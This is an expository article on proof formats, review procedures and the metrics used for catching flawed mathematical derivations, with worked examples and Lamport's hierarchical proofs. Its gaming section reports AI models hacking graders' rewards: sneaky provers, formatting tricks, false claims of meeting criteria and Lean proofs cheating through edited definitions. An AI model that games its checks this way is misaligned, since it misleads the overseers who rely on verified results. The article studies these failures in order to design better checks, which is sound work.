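# Proof formats and review procedures for catching flawed derivations

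## What a flaw is and how catching one is measured

A derivation is a series of steps meant to show that a conclusion must be true if the stated assumptions are. Mathematical proofs are the standard example, but security arguments for cryptographic schemes and deductive arguments in philosophy are also derivations. A flaw is anything that keeps the steps from proving the conclusion, even if the conclusion happens to be true. Examples include a false step, a missing case, an unproved gap, a misused theorem or a changed statement.

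Mathematicians, and more recently AI researchers, have proposed many ways to make flaws easier to find. Some change how the author writes, for instance by asking for numbered hierarchies of steps, self-contained lemmas, explicit lists of cases, or marks on doubtful steps. Others change what the checker, the person or AI system that decides whether the derivation is sound, does. The checker might be told to try to refute the argument or look for a counterexample. Formal proof is the extreme case, in which the author writes every step in a language such as Lean and a computer checks each one against the rules of logic.

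Most derivations are still written in ordinary language, and checking them has become the slow part. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that an AI system can generate a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while a human expert may take days to verify it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

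### A false step in a three-line proof

Here is a small flawed derivation. Let S be a non-empty finite set of non-zero integers, and write |S| for the number of its elements.

Claim: if S never contains both d and −d, then |sum of S| ≥ |S|.

1. S has no opposite pair.
2. So all elements of S have the same sign.
3. So |sum of S| equals the sum of the absolute values of the elements. Each of these is at least 1, so the total is at least |S|.

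Step 2 is false. The set S = {1, −2} has no opposite pair, but its elements have different signs. S has two elements and its sum has absolute value 1, so the claim would require 1 ≥ 2. The claim is therefore also false, and the proof cannot be repaired. The set {5, −2} violates step 2 as well, but the absolute value of its sum is 3, which is at least 2. A checker who tested only the final inequality on that set would find nothing wrong.

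The example simplifies a real error in an AI-written solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses that error as an illustration.

The flaw in step 2 is easy to miss, partly because of the wording. "No opposite pair" sounds close to "no opposite signs", and the word "so" makes the jump seem routine. The steps on either side also look careful, since step 1 only restates the assumption and step 3 would be valid if step 2 were true.

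In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with no published solutions. Expert referees found the same uneven care in the AI solutions, which tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Some justified a key claim by "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the result.

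*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a "smell" that experienced mathematicians pick up before they check any individual step of a proof. It has given readers some protection against flawed proofs because people with poor mathematical intuition tend to write proofs with visible surface problems. The smell is less reliable for proofs written by language models, whose training pushes them towards text that looks like a correct human proof whether or not the reasoning holds. AI checkers can also be misled by how a proof looks. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used a suite of 21 proofs, the baseline AI checkers entirely failed to detect the false statements embedded in the flawed ones.

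### Kinds of flaw

Researchers who grade AI-written proofs have published several classifications of the flaws they find, and these overlap a good deal. In the table, the first and last examples come from *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), and the missing case comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The second example, from *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), is a mistake an AI system made while helping the paper's author, a mathematician.

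| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| False inference | From a < b and c < d, concluding that a − c < b − d. (From 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 this gives 1 < −3.) |
| Result used in a stronger form than its proof supports | Assuming that a second derivative never changes sign, then treating it as a constant. |
| Missing case | Proving a claim for x > M when the statement also covers x < −M. |
| Misused outside theorem | Quoting the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, for a function on an open interval. |
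| Undefined object | "Let m be the smallest positive element of S", when S may have no positive elements. |
| Proof of a different statement | Showing that the terms of a series tend to zero, when the task was to show that the series converges. |

Step 2 of the running example belongs in the second row because it uses a true fact about opposite pairs as if it were a much stronger claim about signs.

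Real cases are messier than the table. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied failures on an earlier batch of First Proof problems. One question concerned two probability measures from quantum field theory. An AI system asserted that the first was equivalent to a simpler, well-understood measure, calling this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without giving a proof or citation. The assertion is false in three dimensions, and it was the point the question was meant to test. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it. In another case, the system proved that a surface could be smoothed near each of its corners but never checked that the local changes were compatible where they overlapped. No individual step was wrong, so a checker who only checked whether each line was true would have passed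 every line. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent AI system for mathematical research, lists related failures in combining the parts of a proof, such as a definition that changes between sections.

Formal proof does not remove the flaw in the last row of the table. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no whole-number solutions for n greater than 2, tacitly assuming that a, b and c start at 1. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* points out that an AI system that allowed zero could produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a similar error occurred in a formalization in kinetic theory, where a class of functions contained only the zero function, so the statement held trivially. Lean accepted the proof, but human reviewers caught the error.

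Flaws also differ in how much damage they do. Kong and colleagues asked experts to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One of their examples is an AI-written proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. The proof used the wrong sign convention for curvature, which is a recoverable error. Its fatal error was to show that any shortest curve must be a circle without showing that a shortest curve exists. The sign error came first, so a checker who stopped at the first error would have reported only the recoverable one.

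A related distinction is between an error and a gap. The grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reserve "critical error" for a step that breaks the logical chain, and "justification gap" for a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. How strictly a checker treats gaps strongly affects every number below.

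The available counts of the most common kinds of flaw depend heavily on who did the classifying. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), 44.4% of 4,547 objections from an automated checking system concerned hidden premises, 24.6% misapplied theorems and 14.9% fabricated citations. Nobody confirmed these objections one by one. Kong and colleagues sorted 94 failed proofs written by GPT-5.5-xhigh and attributed 41 of them to a wrong strategy or a misread problem. Plain miscalculation made up a minor part of both counts.

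### Formats and review procedures

A format is a rule about how the author must write the derivation, such as "every lemma states its own premises." A review procedure specifies who checks the derivation, in what order and with what instructions. In the procedure Kong and colleagues use, an AI checker reads each proof eight times independently, and the proof fails if any reading rejects it.

A proof format needs the author's cooperation, or someone else to rewrite the text, whereas a checker can apply a review procedure without the author's help. Many proposals combine the two. In the method of Barkallah and colleagues, for example, an AI system first rewrites an ordinary proof as a set of self-contained modules (a format) and then checks each module separately (a procedure). If such a combination does better than ordinary reading, experimenters have to remove one part at a time to find out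 which part caused the improvement.

### Detecting a flaw and locating it

A checker can reject a flawed derivation for a bad reason. Suppose someone rejects the three-line proof above, saying that step 3 never justifies "each of these is at least 1". They are right to reject the proof, but their objection is wrong because the elements are non-zero integers. An author who followed it would add a sentence to step 3 and resubmit the proof without fixing the flaw in step 2.

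Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5-xhigh on a collection of 888 AI-written proofs that experts had annotated. The model rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when the scoring also considered where it located the errors and why it objected. Even that score is generous, because the model earned half credit for rejecting an invalid proof even if it missed the fatal error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors and 25 were structurally incomplete or referred incorrectly to earlier steps.

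In a stricter test, the checker must label every step. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 200 proofs, half of them correct. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs, and all four made mistakes on the same 26. Part of the shortfall may be due to errors in the reference labels, which came from Lean and a language model, with no human annotators. When another model audited a sample from the larger pool behind the benchmark, it judged 13 of 30 steps labelled "unjustified assumption" to be sound.

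### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a checker finds flaws. Recall is the share of real flaws that the checker finds. Precision is the share of the checker's objections that identify real flaws. A false alarm is an objection to a sound step.

Take a derivation of 20 steps, 4 of them flawed. A checker objects to 5 steps, and 3 of those objections are right.

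- recall = flaws found / all flaws = 3/4 = 75%
- precision = correct objections / all objections = 3/5 = 60%
- false alarms = 5 − 3 = 2

It is easy to raise either recall or precision alone. If 4 of a derivation's 20 steps were flawed, a checker who objected to every step would have 100% recall but only 20% precision. A checker who objected only to the most blatant flaw would have 100% precision but only 25% recall.

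Precision also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a checker rejects 90% of flawed derivations and 10% of sound ones. If half of 100 derivations are flawed, the checker makes 45 correct rejections and 5 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. If only 10 are flawed, the same checker makes 9 correct rejections and 9 false alarms, and its precision drops to 50%.

Studies also differ in what they count. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and asked a language model whether each one covered an unproved claim. They report a precision of 5/5, counted over objections, and a recall of 4/8, counted over proofs. All eight proofs contained at least one such claim, and the tool caught at least one in four of the eight proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the first wrong step and every later step as incorrect. Under that convention the three-line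 proof has two bad steps, and a checker who objected only to step 2 would score a recall of one half despite having found the only flaw. The meaning of "positive" also varies. Barkallah and colleagues use it for a proof with an error, while Kong and colleagues use it for a valid proof, so what Kong and colleagues call the true negative rate is recall for whole proofs.

False alarms often occur when a checker holds the derivation to the wrong standard. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the errors that an AI judge had reported and overturned three. The judge had compared the AI-written proofs with longer human ones that also dealt with cubes, and it objected to a missing case even though the propositions were only about squares. Excessive strictness is the more common cause, at least for one strong model. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5-xhigh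 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance about a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. Somebody then has to read each objection and work out that the step was fine.

To compute recall or precision, researchers need to know where the real flaws are, and one way to know is to plant them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in empirical research papers, which makes recall simple to measure. Precision can't be measured this way, because an objection that matches no planted error may still be correct, and only an expert can tell. No one knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones that authors make on their own.

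Barkallah and colleagues avoid that last problem by collecting 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. The precision figures from this collection are only lower bounds, because the authors may have missed other errors or corrected them without saying so. Barkallah and colleagues can count false alarms directly in their other new collection, which contains 16 proofs and uses the First Proof referee reports. These reports record what is wrong as well as where.

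## Checkability, and how an author can game a format

Nobody chose planted errors, or the errors that authors later correct, for their ability to get past a checker. Recall on such errors therefore measures how well a format or procedure works against honest mistakes. It is a poor guide to how well it works against an author who writes fifty drafts and submits whichever one passes, or an AI system whose training rewarded it each time a grader accepted its proof, because the flaws that reach the reader are then mostly the ones the checker misses.

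Suppose a format requires a reason in brackets after every step of the earlier three-line proof about sets of integers. An author who had confused "no opposite pair" with "no opposite signs" would have to write a reason for step 2, and might notice that there isn't one. But an author who only wants the proof to pass could write "(by step 1)", which meets the rule, leaves the flaw in place, and makes the step look better supported.

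### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, give a definition of checkability that covers both kinds of author. They call the author a prover and the checker a verifier, and they require two things:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: on every problem, the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those of any adversarial prover from the same family of models.

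Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve on their own. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and one that accepts everything is complete as long as the helpful prover is always right.

Soundness is much stronger than high recall. Recall is an average over some collection of flawed derivations, whereas soundness covers every author in the family, including one that searches for the checker's weak spots. A checker could catch 95% of honest errors and still be useless against such an author if the other 5% follow a pattern the author can find and repeat. The guarantee covers only authors "from the same family", so a more capable author might still find weak spots that this family cannot. No real checker meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aim for high acceptance of the helpful prover's correct solutions and low acceptance of wrong solutions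 produced by a limited amount of adversarial training.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness confuses checkability with correctness. In their version, the verifier only has to accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. That seems closer to ordinary usage, since a student's proofs can be easy to check even if some of them are wrong.

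### Three sources of flaws

How much a weak spot in a format matters depends on how flaws arise. When the author is honest, flaws come from misunderstandings and slips. Few of these happen to fall in any particular weak spot, and the author also wants to find them, so a format that makes the author spell things out can help a lot.

A person or program may generate many drafts of a derivation and keep one that the checker accepts. Even if every draft is an honest attempt, this selection favours drafts whose flaws the checker can't detect.

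Training a model against the checker adjusts the model after each accepted proof so that it writes more proofs like that one. If the checker accepts a certain kind of flawed proof, the model will write that kind more often.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of flawed drafts. If an author submits 50 flawed drafts and the checker's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

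1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Fourteen drafts are already enough for a better than even chance.

This assumes that all the drafts are flawed, as they might be when the problem is beyond the author. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the general case. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct draft, and f the chance that it accepts a flawed one. A random draft is then correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the author writes N drafts and submits a random one of those accepted, the chance of submitting a correct derivation is

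(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything. It approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted drafts that are correct, and writing more drafts does nothing to improve it. Here is what the formula gives for a checker that accepts 90% of correct drafts and 5% of flawed ones, when the author writes 50 drafts:

| Share of drafts that are correct | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that an accepted draft is correct |
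|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | 95% |
| 10% | over 99% | 67% |
| 1% | 95% | 15% |
| 0% | 92% | 0% |

So the same checker is reliable on problems the author finds easy and nearly worthless on ones the author can hardly ever solve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had made the underlying point about computer programs checked by automatic tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. More attempts cannot lower the rate at which the tests pass wrong programs, and this limits accuracy however much computing power is available. When they penalized wrong acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

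Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted some solutions and rejected others, and asked human experts to re-mark a sample of the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% of them wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. These figures match the trend predicted in the table, but they don't separate the effect of persistence from that of difficulty, because harder problems need more attempts and also have fewer correct drafts. Two AI judges re-marked the same kind of sample and found the same trend at much lower rates, judging 24% and 13% of solutions wrong in the hardest group, compared with the experts' 49%.

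The figure of 0.92 depends heavily on the checker's mistakes being independent, and real mistakes are correlated. Correlation can make repeated rewriting less useful to an author. If the 5% comes from one problem in twenty on which the checker accepts any flawed draft, rewriting doesn't help on the other nineteen.

Correlated errors also make adding checkers less effective. Five independent checkers that each pass 5% of flawed drafts would all pass the same flawed draft about three times in ten million, but AI judges are far from independent. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote can even increase the share of wrong answers among those accepted. This happens when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. For example, the rate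 might rise from 30% to 36% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.2, but from 90% to 95% for right answers, a factor of about 1.06. Iyengar's judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### The Cognitive Well

Selection gets stronger when the author can read the checker's objections and revise. In many AI systems for writing proofs, a solver writes a proof, a grader (often the same model with a different prompt) lists its flaws, and the solver tries again. Huang and Yang (2025) describe a well-known system of this type in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. It accepts a proof only if the proof passes the grader five times. They write that their grader seldom misses critical errors, but that they have no quantitative results on it.

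Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that such systems can get stuck in a "Cognitive Well", where revision converges on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader rate as basically correct. They cite an earlier evaluation by Luong and colleagues, in which Huang and Yang's system produced solutions with perfect internal marks on 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems. Most of those solutions were completely wrong when judged with the help of a reference solution.

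Dang and colleagues then ran the system once themselves and found one accepted solution that deserved no marks. The task was to find all functions satisfying an equation, and the solution opened by admitting that it was incomplete. It had proved that f(x) = 1/x is the only injective solution (one that never takes the same value twice), but it had not ruled out non-injective solutions. This is a basic flaw, because it leaves the required statement unproved. When Dang and colleagues ran the grader on this text 20 more times, it accepted the solution 6 times. When they deleted only the admission and ran it another 20 times, it never accepted the solution. Their explanation is that the admission led the grader to check only whether the partial results were true, and not whether they proved the theorem.

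The selection arithmetic also applies when a proof must pass five times in a row. At 6 acceptances in 20, the probability of five independent passes in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A system that got 300 such chances would be slightly more likely than not to accept the proof at least once. Luong and colleagues allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem, with up to 30 rounds of revision in each.

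The grader that agrees best with human marks may not be the best choice for such a loop. Dang and colleagues compared two versions of their grader on human-marked solutions. The plain version put 28% of solutions in the same mark band as the humans did, failed 26% of the good ones and passed 17% of the bad ones. A version that could also read three earlier attempts at the problem agreed with the humans 50% of the time but passed 27% of the bad solutions. The plain version still gave better results inside the system. This makes sense because wrongly failing a proof leads to another round of work, whereas the search ends once a flawed proof is passed.

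Their main remedy is to take the doubtful claims out of a stalled proof and give each one, along with its negation, to copies of the solver that have not seen the proof. This step seems to help a good deal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the full system scored 55% on the 30 problems, compared with 34% without the step and with a generous computing budget.

It is less certain why checking claims in isolation helps. Dang and colleagues believe that a flawed proof distorts judgement of the claims inside it. To test this, they took 73 extracted claims, of which the system had settled 30 in isolation, and ran them again with parts of the original proof attempts included. This time the system settled 25. They stress that it no longer settled 20 of the original 30. But it also settled 15 claims that it had failed to settle in isolation, so much of the change could be ordinary variation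 between runs. They also did not compare the results with those from adding irrelevant text of the same length.

### Prover-verifier games

None of this requires any training against the checker. The founding experiment on what happens when researchers add training, and on whether they can use it to make solutions more checkable, is the one by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. Adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021, they trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems with known answers. Each round had three stages:

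1. A small verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. In the main run, its original training had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.
2. A larger prover received a prompt assigning it one of two roles, and reinforcement learning adjusted it accordingly. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing to the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for solutions that were incorrect and convincing. Solutions that convinced the verifier less than average received a flat penalty in both roles.
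3. The new solutions joined the verifier's training data. Both models went back to their starting weights, and the next round began.

The verifier sees one solution at a time, unlike in debate, where a judge hears opposing sides together.

Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to find errors that convinced the verifier. A verifier ten times smaller than the one in the main run made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Meanwhile, the errors that got through became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The sneaky solution is routine and careful except that, after adding up the rooms correctly, it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The true quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are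 enough and each person owes $75, not $100.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. For comparison, they trained another prover for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the helpful prover from the game, the contractors' accuracy rose from round to round, even though the training had used only a small AI verifier. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and it solved considerably more problems than that model.

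The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. If that result is right, flaws that get past a small AI checker also tend to get past people, which makes human readers a less reliable backstop. But the result comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only 10 contractors took part, and they had at most one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected their judgements, and fatigue alone could produce a decline. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning. The evidence that honest solutions became easier to check is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how people cope with dishonest ones.

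Checkability also lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers.

Another limitation is that a solution in this experiment counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer key, even if the argument was bad. This matters more for proofs than for word problems, because a proof task usually states the conclusion in the question and so has no answer key.

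### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss of accuracy by using the same text to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator is penalized for any change to the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, learns to write convincing solutions that reach a wrong one.

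On 1,024 grade-school test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and its translated solutions scored 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own implementation of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to fool the verifier. The faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organized.

The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, but the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee point out that in their version of the ordinary game, the prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the low score. They also did not test the translated solutions with human readers, so nobody knows whether people find them easier to check.

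The translator can also hide flaws, and only the verifier protects the reader from them. The translator's training compares only final answers, not steps, so it could replace a bad step with a plausible one. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. On those, a translator that keeps the solver's answer has to write a solution with a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee acknowledge in their mathematical analysis of the game that the faithful and sneaky translators then have the same task.

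### When the grader supplies the reward

Developers now train proof-writing models on the marks of AI graders. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on olympiad problems. For each problem, one AI system wrote a marking scheme worth seven points, and another used it to mark the model's proofs. The model's marks and its scores on two separate sets of proof problems both rose during training, so this kind of training can work. Barkallah and colleagues hope that reliable automatic verification, such as their module-by-module checking, will provide better rewards for it.

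In one experiment, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the answer key for grade-school problems with a small AI judge. Without safeguards, the judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's real accuracy peaked early. The model had started to fill its solutions with extra brackets and formatting tags, which fooled the judge but would have been obvious to a human reader.

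Other forms of gaming look more like ordinary writing. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models trained on marks for meeting a list of criteria. As training went on, their answers increasingly claimed to meet the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation the question had asked for, and the judge could still give them high marks. The marks fell when a judge re-marked the suspicious answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every criterion met. Authors can do the same with any format that asks them to confirm something, such as "all cases are covered".

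A grader can be unbiased on average and still be easy to game. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its AI grader gave 10.8% of solutions more than one mark too many and 12.2% more than one mark too few. These errors roughly cancel in an average, but an author who is selected or trained on the marks benefits only from the generous ones. The causes of generous marking that the paper identifies include solutions that look complete and a tendency to treat a fatal gap as a minor omission.

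Checkers can game their rewards too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to match the scores that human experts had given to proofs. But the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the objections. They then trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the objections were real, and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

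The proof writer in the same project, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based part of its reward on how accurately it assessed its own proofs, and they kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were harder to check.

In the last two rounds of training, AI-generated labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the AI labels agreed well with expert judgements. But their procedure labels a proof as correct if repeated AI checks find no genuine problem, so a flawed proof enters the training data as correct if every check misses the flaw. This is a serious weakness, because Iyengar's judges often all accepted the same wrong answers.

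Formal proof does not prevent gaming, because an automatic pipeline still has to decide which files count as proofs of the theorem. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate of a model they were training to write Lean proofs suddenly jumped around the 80th training step. Their pipeline confirmed that each file compiled and that the statement of the target theorem had not changed. But it let the model edit everything around the statement, including commands and helper definitions, and the model had learned to cheat through those edits. After 100 steps, its proofs passed the old checks on 999 of 1,024 problems, but only 286 passed a new check that looked for cheating.

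Wang and colleagues went back to step 80 and continued training with the repaired check. The resulting model passed the old checks on only 702 problems, but 499 of those proofs also passed the new one. The repair therefore produced more valid proofs, although about 200 of the 702 still contained cheating.

### Four questions for every format

These cases suggest four questions to ask of any format or review procedure, beyond its recall on honest mistakes.

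1. Where can the flaw move? A rule that exposes flaws in one place may leave room for them in another. In the Lean case they moved from the proof into the definitions around it. When a format requires a reason after each step, they can move into the reasons.

2. What does moving it cost the author? Writing "(by step 1)" costs almost nothing. If the format instead required a separate proof that a set with no opposite pair has elements of only one sign, the author would have to argue for a short false statement, which anyone could refute with {1, −2}. For AI authors, researchers can measure this cost as Kirchner and colleagues did, by counting the training steps that a sneaky prover needs to fool the checker.

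3. What does the format cost an honest author? It may demand extra writing, a second model to do the rewriting, or a loss of accuracy like the one in the original prover-verifier game. Wrongly rejected proofs belong here too. A checker that fails a quarter of good solutions may be tolerable for a machine that can try again in minutes, but much less so for a mathematician who has to answer each objection.

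4. Is failure visible? Stray brackets and a sudden jump in the success rate both gave the game away. In a Cognitive Well the grader's marks look just as they would for a correct proof, and it takes a reference solution or an independent expert to reveal the difference.

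## Hierarchical proofs and what readers do with them

Since the early 1990s, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport has promoted a hierarchical proof format. He breaks a proof into numbered steps, proves each step using smaller numbered steps, and names every fact so that later steps can cite it. Requiring a bracketed reason for every step is a crude version of this format.

The format grew out of Lamport's work on algorithms that run on several processors at once. Proofs about such algorithms are seldom deep, but they involve many details. *How to Write a Proof* introduced the format, and in a note on that paper Lamport recalls that he kept losing track of what he had proved and borrowed the idea of a hierarchy from programmers. His *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)* places hierarchical proofs between ordinary proofs, which are easy to write but also easy to get wrong,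 and mechanical proof checking, which makes it almost impossible to prove a false statement but also very hard to prove a true one.

### Lamport's format step by step

In his shortest account, *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022), Lamport defines a proof as either a short paragraph or a sequence of statements that each have their own proof. An author who follows the format works like this:

1. Split the theorem into numbered assumptions and a goal, marked "assume" and "prove".
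2. Write the main steps of the argument as assertions. Lamport finds proofs easiest to read with about four to ten steps at each level.
3. Under each step, give a reason that cites by name the facts it uses. These can be assumptions, earlier steps or known theorems.
4. Close with a step that reads "Q.E.D.", which stands for the goal itself, and give a reason for that step too.
5. Wherever a reason is not obvious, replace it with an indented list of smaller steps. Step 2 then has steps 2.1, 2.2 and so on, and this list ends with its own Q.E.D.

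The author has to decide how far to break down the steps of a proof. The rule of thumb in Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1993) is to expand until the lowest steps are obvious, and then to expand those steps once more.

Some steps change the goal or the facts the author may use. An assume/prove step introduces assumptions that hold only inside that step's own proof. A "suffices" step replaces the current goal with one that implies it. A "case" step proves the goal under one extra assumption, and the closing step must show that the cases cover every possibility.

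The format also restricts which steps a reason may cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 may use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, along with any assumptions in force. It cannot use step 2.4.1, because the author may have proved 2.4.1 under a temporary assumption that no longer holds. In ordinary prose this mistake is easy to make and hard to spot, since "suppose n is even" might apply to just the next sentence or to the next two pages.

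Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, tries the format on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus* that a function f is increasing on an interval if its derivative is positive there. Spivak begins, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b." He then uses the mean value theorem to find a point between a and b where the derivative equals (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a), and concludes that f(b) > f(a).

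When Lamport turns the first sentence into a numbered step, he cannot justify it, because the interval might contain only one point. He cannot write the closing step either, because Spivak never explains why f(b) > f(a) proves the theorem. Both problems disappear if the proof opens with "It suffices to assume that a and b are points in the interval with a < b, and to prove f(b) > f(a)." Expanding the next step shows that the proof also needs f to be continuous, because it uses the mean value theorem. Continuity follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier in the book, which the proof does not mention.

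The theorem is true, and no mathematician would call Spivak's proof of it flawed. The example shows that the hierarchical format exposes unstated reasoning whether or not the omission affects the proof's correctness. This helps authors look for errors, but it also gives checkers some extra work on steps that were already correct.

### What step 2 would have to cite

Here is the earlier three-line proof about sets of integers in Lamport's format, with its first two steps keeping their numbers.

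```
Assume  A1. S is a non-empty finite set of non-zero integers.
        A2. S never contains both d and −d.
Prove   |sum of S| ≥ |S|.
```

1. For every d in S, −d is not in S.
     Reason: A2.
2. All elements of S have the same sign.
     Reason: ???
3. |sum of S| = the sum of the elements' absolute values.
     Reason: 2, since numbers of the same sign do not cancel.
4. The sum of the elements' absolute values ≥ |S|.
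     Reason: A1, since each element has absolute value at least 1.
5. Q.E.D.
     Reason: 3 and 4.
```

Step 2 can cite only A1, A2 and step 1. An honest author who made the original mistake may well write "1", find it obvious, and move on. This is where the extra level helps:

```
2. All elements of S have the same sign.
   2.1. It suffices to assume that x and y are in S,
        with x > 0 and y < 0, and to prove a contradiction.
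          Reason: A1, since every element is positive or negative.
   2.2. y = −x.
          Reason: ???
   2.3. Q.E.D.
          Reason: 1, 2.1 and 2.2.
```

The author now has to explain why a positive and a negative element of S must be each other's negatives, and none of the usable facts implies this. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, with x = 1 and y = −2. The step that the original proof marked only with "so" is now written as an equation that anyone can see is false.

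### Leron's levels

Uri Leron, a mathematics educator, proposed a different kind of hierarchy in 1983. He wanted students to see the main idea of a proof before its details. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, reproduce his main example, a proof that there are infinitely many "triadic" primes, meaning primes such as 3, 7 and 11 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. It runs roughly as follows:

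- Level 1. Suppose there are only finitely many, p₁ = 3, p₂, …, pₙ. We will construct a number M that none of them divides but that has a triadic prime factor. This is a contradiction.
- Between levels. How should we choose M? The number 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 1 might be a prime of the wrong kind. The number 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 3 is divisible by 3. Leaving p₁ out of the product solves the problem.
- Level 2. Let M = 4p₂⋯pₙ + 3. Here are the reasons why M has both properties, one of which relies on a lemma.
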